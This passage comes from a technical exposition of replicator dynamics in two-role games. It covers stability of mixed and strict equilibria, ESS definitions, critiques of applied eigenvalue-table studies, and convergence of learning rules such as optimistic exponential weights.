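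The role that starts with more Hawks ends up playing only Hawk, and the other role ends up playing only Dove. This holds from any interior starting point, because the difference between the two populations' log-odds of Hawk changes at the rate 2(*h* − *k*). If owners start with 51 percent Hawks and intruders with 49, the shares reach 99 and 1 percent after about 11 units of time. Owners then earn 2 and intruders 0. The average of 1 per player is twice what everyone earned at the one-population ESS, because nobody gets hurt.

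### The Jacobian at a mixed equilibrium

Let (*p*, *q*) be an equilibrium at which both roles use all their strategies, and let *z* and *w* be the displacements of the two populations, whose entries each sum to zero. With $Q_p=\operatorname{diag}(p)-pp'$ as before, the linear approximation is

$$\begin{pmatrix}\dot z\\ \dot w\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0&Q_pA\\ Q_qB&0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}z\\ w\end{pmatrix}.$$

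The diagonal blocks are zero because all strategies in a role earn the same at the equilibrium, and moving shares within the role doesn't change those payoffs. The tangent eigenvalues therefore sum to zero, so they can't all have negative real parts. They also come in pairs λ and −λ, because if (*z*, *w*) is an eigenvector for λ, then (*z*, −*w*) is one for −λ. Either some eigenvalue has a positive real part and the equilibrium is unstable, or they all lie on the imaginary axis and the Jacobian test is inconclusive.

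With two strategies in each role,

$$\lambda^2=p_1p_2\,q_1q_2\,(a_{11}-a_{12}-a_{21}+a_{22})(b_{11}-b_{12}-b_{21}+b_{22}).$$

For owners and intruders, the right-hand side is (1/16)(−2)(−2) = ¼, which gives the eigenvalues ±½ found above. A negative right-hand side gives purely imaginary eigenvalues.

The standard example is matching pennies. Two players each show a coin, and the first wins 1 from the second if the coins match and loses 1 if they don't. If *x* and *y* are now the shares of Heads in the two populations,

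$$\dot x=2x(1-x)(2y-1),\qquad \dot y=2y(1-y)(1-2x).$$

At the only equilibrium, where both shares are one half, $\lambda^2=(1/16)(4)(-4)=-1$, so the eigenvalues are ±*i*. Under the full equation, the time derivative of the logarithm of *x*(1 − *x*)*y*(1 − *y*) is the sum of 2(1 − 2*x*)(2*y* − 1) from the first population and 2(1 − 2*y*)(1 − 2*x*) from the second, which cancel. The product is therefore constant along each solution, and its level curves are closed loops around the equilibrium.

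A population pair that starts at (0.5, 0.9) moves to (0.9, 0.5), then to (0.5, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.5), and returns to its starting point after about 8 units of time. Very small loops take 2π ≈ 6.3 units. When the second population shows mostly Heads, Heads spreads in the first. The second then switches to Tails, the first follows, and the cycle repeats.

The sum of the two relative entropies, *H*(*x*) + *H*(*y*), stays constant in every zero-sum game with a fully mixed equilibrium, so one population can approach its equilibrium mixture only while the other moves away. The equilibrium is therefore Lyapunov stable but doesn't attract. With more strategies the motion need not be a simple loop, and Hofbauer and Sigmund cite a study that found chaos in a version of rock–paper–scissors with two roles.

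### Volume and strict equilibria

Imaginary eigenvalues leave open whether higher-order terms could make a mixed equilibrium attract. A change of coordinates that Hofbauer and Sigmund recommend rules this out. Let $u_i=\log(x_i/x_n)$ and $v_j=\log(y_j/y_m)$. Since the average payoff cancels in a ratio of shares,

$$\dot u_i=(Ay)_i-(Ay)_n,\qquad \dot v_j=(Bx)_j-(Bx)_m .$$

The rate of change of *u* depends only on the second population, and that of *v* only on the first, so no coordinate appears in its own rate of change. The flow therefore has zero divergence and preserves volume. If a fully mixed equilibrium attracted all nearby states, the flow would eventually carry a small ball around it into a ball of half the radius, reducing its volume. So no fully mixed equilibrium is asymptotically stable.

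This conclusion is specific to the replicator equation. Maynard Smith used a version that adds a constant to make payoffs positive, then divides each population's growth rates by its average payoff. In a single population, the division changes only the speed of movement along the paths. With two populations, the averages differ, so the paths themselves change. In matching pennies, the eigenvalues stay imaginary, but the product *x*(1 − *x*)*y*(1 − *y*) rises over time and the mixed equilibrium attracts.

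According to Hofbauer and Sigmund, a rest point of the standard replicator equation is asymptotically stable exactly when it is a strict Nash equilibrium. In a game with roles, this means a pair of pure strategies, each of which is the only best reply to the other. Near such a pair, the share of every alternative strategy shrinks exponentially.

1. If both roles mix, consider only the strategies in use. The rest point is fully mixed in that smaller game, and the volume argument shows that it can't attract.
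2. If one role mixes and the other doesn't, the strategies in the mixture all earn the same against the other role's single strategy. The mixing population can then be in any proportions without moving, so the rest point doesn't attract.
3. If both roles play pure strategies, the pair must be a Nash equilibrium, because better strategies would otherwise spread. It must also be strict. If an alternative tied, a population that mixed the two would stay where it is, as in step 2.

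In a single population, a strategy can be evolutionarily stable even if an invader does equally well against it, as long as invaders do worse against each other than the strategy does against them. When players have different roles, invaders in one role never meet each other, so a strategy that ties with such an invader is not evolutionarily stable.

### ESSs of a game with roles

The definition of an ESS needs a symmetric game. A game with two roles becomes symmetric if chance assigns the roles and each strategy specifies what to do in both. Selten proved in 1980 that an ESS of this symmetrised game must be a strict equilibrium. If some other behaviour in the first role does equally well against the residents, a mutant can adopt it and copy the residents in the second role. The mutant then earns as much against residents as a resident does. It also earns as much against other mutants as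 a resident does, because mutants and residents differ only in the first role, where both face the same second-role behaviour. The second ESS condition requires residents to do strictly better against mutants than mutants do, so the residents' strategy is not an ESS.

In Hawk–Dove with equally likely roles, the rule "Hawk as owner, Dove as intruder" earns 1 on average against itself. Against this rule, always playing Hawk or always playing Dove earns ½, and the opposite rule, "Dove as owner, Hawk as intruder", earns 0. The first rule is therefore an ESS, and so is the opposite rule.

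When the same individuals take both roles, the replicator dynamic applies to pairs of behaviours, one for each role. Write $s_{ij}$ for the share of individuals who play *i* in the first role and *j* in the second. Hofbauer and Sigmund note that the ratio $s_{11}s_{22}/(s_{12}s_{21})$ stays constant. If it equals 1, the two behaviours are statistically independent, and the dynamic reduces to the two-population equation. In games like matching pennies, the orbits are closed when the ratio is 1. For other values they usually spiral, inwards on one side of 1 and outwards on the other.

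### Eigenvalue tables in applied studies

Many applied papers model two or three parties with two strategies each. They compute the Jacobian at every pure profile and call a profile an ESS if all its eigenvalues are negative. *Open Data in the Digital Economy* (Li, Pi and colleagues, 2025) does this for data providers choosing whether to publish high-quality data, users choosing whether to acquire it, and regulators choosing whether to regulate.

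Each party's equation has the form $\dot x=x(1-x)g$, where *g* is the advantage of the first strategy and depends only on the other parties. At a pure profile, *x*(1 − *x*) is zero for every party, so the off-diagonal entries of the Jacobian are zero. The diagonal entry is *g* if *x* = 0 and −*g* if *x* = 1, and in both cases it equals what the party would gain by switching strategies. All eigenvalues are therefore negative exactly when every party would lose by switching, so the test finds the strict equilibria. By Selten's theorem, the label "ESS" is correct for these equilibria and for no other states.

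The following figures use the parameters of one of Li and colleagues' simulations, with a value of 0.5 for the users' ability to extract value from data. If *x* is the share of providers that publish high-quality data, *y* the share of users that acquire data and *s* the share of regulators that regulate, the advantages of these choices are 7*y* + 2*s* − 6 for providers, 9.5*x* + 2*s* − 3.5 for users and 4*xy* − 2 for regulators.

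| High quality | Acquire | Regulate | Eigenvalues (providers, users, regulators) | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | −6, −3.5, −2 | yes |
| yes | no | no | 6, 6, −2 | no |
| no | yes | no | 1, 3.5, −2 | no |
| yes | yes | no | −1, −6, 2 | no |
| no | no | yes | −4, −1.5, 2 | no |
| yes | no | yes | 4, 8, 2 | no |
| no | yes | yes | 3, 1.5, 2 | no |
| yes | yes | yes | −3, −8, −2 | yes |

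There are two strict equilibria, one with full cooperation and one with none. We can't tell from the table which one the parties will reach, because that depends on where they start. Li and colleagues start their simulations with all three shares at one half and report that the final share of users who acquire data jumps from 0 to 1 when the users' ability passes a threshold. But both profiles are strict at every setting in that experiment. The jump happens where the boundary between the two basins of attraction passes the starting point, so other initial shares would give a different threshold.

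The basin boundary contains a rest point at which 37 percent of providers publish high-quality data, 86 percent of users acquire data and nobody regulates. Li and colleagues miss this point, listing only eight pure rest points and one interior one. This doesn't change their ESS labels because mixed states never attract in such a model. They rule out the interior point as an ESS because its eigenvalues sum to zero. The volume argument, which works for any number of roles, completes their reasoning.

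Shi, Miao and colleagues (2023), in *How to promote the sustainable development of virtual reality technology for training*, apply the same rule to a game between a government, construction firms and workers. They ran 100 simulations for each of four stages of adoption, and all of them ended at the predicted profile, which is better evidence about the outcome than a run from one starting point. Their model treats the government's strategy as a probability that evolves like a population share, which is hard to justify for a single government. Whether a profile is strict doesn't depend on this assumption, but the simulated paths and speeds do.

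The rule fails for mixed states of a single population, which can pass the Jacobian test without being ESSs.

### When members of a role also meet each other

The results above assume that players only meet players in the other role. If owners also compete with other owners, the diagonal blocks of the Jacobian are no longer zero and a mixed state can attract. Suppose each matching-pennies player also loses 0.2 when they meet a member of their own population who shows the same side. The eigenvalues at the even mixture become −0.1 ± *i*, and a small displacement shrinks to about 53 percent of its size with each turn around the equilibrium. The sum of the relative entropies now decreases over time, which proves convergence.

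Dubey, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamical stability of evolutionarily stable strategy in asymmetric games*, compare three ways to define an ESS for such games. All of them consider states close to the equilibrium:

- residents do better than the population average in both roles;
- the residents' advantages in the two roles have a positive sum;
- residents do better in at least one role.

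Cressman introduced the last condition, the two-species ESS, and proved that such a state is asymptotically stable. Dubey and colleagues recommend the strictest definition. They show that under either of the first two, the sum of the relative entropies is a Lyapunov function. For a mixed two-species ESS with encounters between players in the same role, a weighted sum of the relative entropies is a Lyapunov function.

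Dubey and colleagues also claim to refute Cressman's theorem with unstable pure profiles that they say satisfy his condition, but the counterexamples fail. In the first, the second player earns 2/3 at the profile and would earn 1 by switching, so the profile isn't a Nash equilibrium. They checked only nearby states in which both populations had changed. If only the second population changes, residents do worse in that role and tie in the other, which violates the condition. Their other unstable example has the same defect.

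The same check matters for mixed equilibria when players never meet others in their own role. If only one population moves, residents tie with mutants in both roles, so no mixed state meets the strict condition. The even mixture in matching pennies meets only a weaker condition. Hofbauer and Sigmund call such an equilibrium a Nash–Pareto pair, meaning that no joint deviation among the best replies to it benefits both sides. They show that a fully mixed equilibrium has this property exactly when the game is zero-sum after rescaling one side's payoffs and adding constants that don't affect anyone's choice. They also conjecture that any isolated, stable mixed equilibrium of a two-role game has this property.

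### Which mixed equilibria players can learn

Some adjustment rules can reach mixed equilibria of two-role games. In *Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational*, So and Ma (2025) study games with any number of players who use smoothed best replies. Each player's smoothed reply is the strategy that maximises payoff minus β times a convex penalty, which keeps the strategy away from the boundary. The player then moves a fraction η of the way to that reply. If the penalty is entropy, the smoothed reply is the logit choice from the previous section with noise level β.

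Their criterion is *uniform stability*. It uses the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how each player's incentives respond to the others' strategies and has zero diagonal blocks, as above. The equilibrium is uniformly stable if the eigenvalues remain purely imaginary when each player's block of rows is multiplied by any positive definite matrix. This rescaling covers every way a player might turn incentives into changes of strategy, including the replicator dynamic.

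If a game has a unique Nash equilibrium and uniform stability holds throughout a neighbourhood of it, every smoothed best-reply rule of this type converges locally to a point near the equilibrium when η is small enough. The remaining error shrinks as β does. If the equilibrium itself isn't uniformly stable, some penalty makes the process unstable at every η once β is small. Another theorem extends the convergence result to equilibria with unused strategies, provided that each of these earns strictly less than the strategies in use.

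Matching pennies shows how the step and the noise interact. With an entropy penalty, one round multiplies small displacements by $1-\eta\pm i\eta/\beta$, so the process converges when

$$\eta<\frac{2\beta^2}{1+\beta^2}.$$

At β = 0.1 players may move at most about 2 percent of the way per round. More accurate replies require smaller steps, and So and Ma's guarantee that *T* rounds bring players within an error of order $T^{-1/2}$ reflects this slowdown. For owners and intruders, by contrast, the mixed equilibrium is unstable at every η when β is below ½.

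So and Ma also connect uniform stability to welfare. They consider the difference between each player's payoff and what that player's equilibrium strategy would earn against the same opponents. If uniform stability holds in a neighbourhood of the equilibrium, no small joint change in strategies makes all these differences positive. In matching pennies the differences are 4*de* and −4*de* for deviations *d* and *e*, so they are never both positive. For owners and intruders both differences are −2*de*, so both sides gain when one plays Hawk more often than at equilibrium and the other less often.

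Plain multiplicative weights spirals away from the matching-pennies equilibrium at any step size. Hadiji and Sachs (2026), in *Stability and Convergence of Optimistic Exponential Weights with Asymmetric Step Sizes*, analyse a different remedy. The optimistic version replaces the opponent's current strategy $y_t$ with the extrapolation $2y_t-y_{t-1}$, which is what the opponent would play next if the latest change repeated.

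The state of this process consists of four lists of shares, the current and previous strategies of both players. Hadiji and Sachs restrict the Jacobian to displacements in which each list sums to zero, just as the tangent eigenvalues require. As with discrete generations, the equilibrium attracts if all remaining eigenvalues have modulus below one. In matching pennies, with the same step η for both players, the largest modulus is:

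| Step η | Plain weights | Optimistic weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.005 | 0.995 |
| 0.3 | 1.044 | 0.949 |
| 0.5 | 1.118 | 0.707 |
| 0.6 | 1.166 | 1.057 |

The optimistic rule works best at a step size of one half, just below its stability limit of $1/\sqrt3\approx0.577$. When the players' step sizes differ, stability depends only on their product, which must be below 1/3. Strict equilibria are stable and the mixed equilibrium of owners and intruders is unstable, whatever the step sizes.

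These thresholds are local. For zero-sum games with finitely many fixed points, Hadiji and Sachs also prove convergence from every interior start if the product of the steps, times the square of the largest absolute payoff, is at most 1/6. They also ran experiments on a variant of matching pennies that isn't zero-sum. When they made the steps more unequal while keeping their product just inside the local limit, fewer starting points came close to the equilibrium within 10,000 rounds. They could not tell whether the basin had shrunk or convergence had only slowed.
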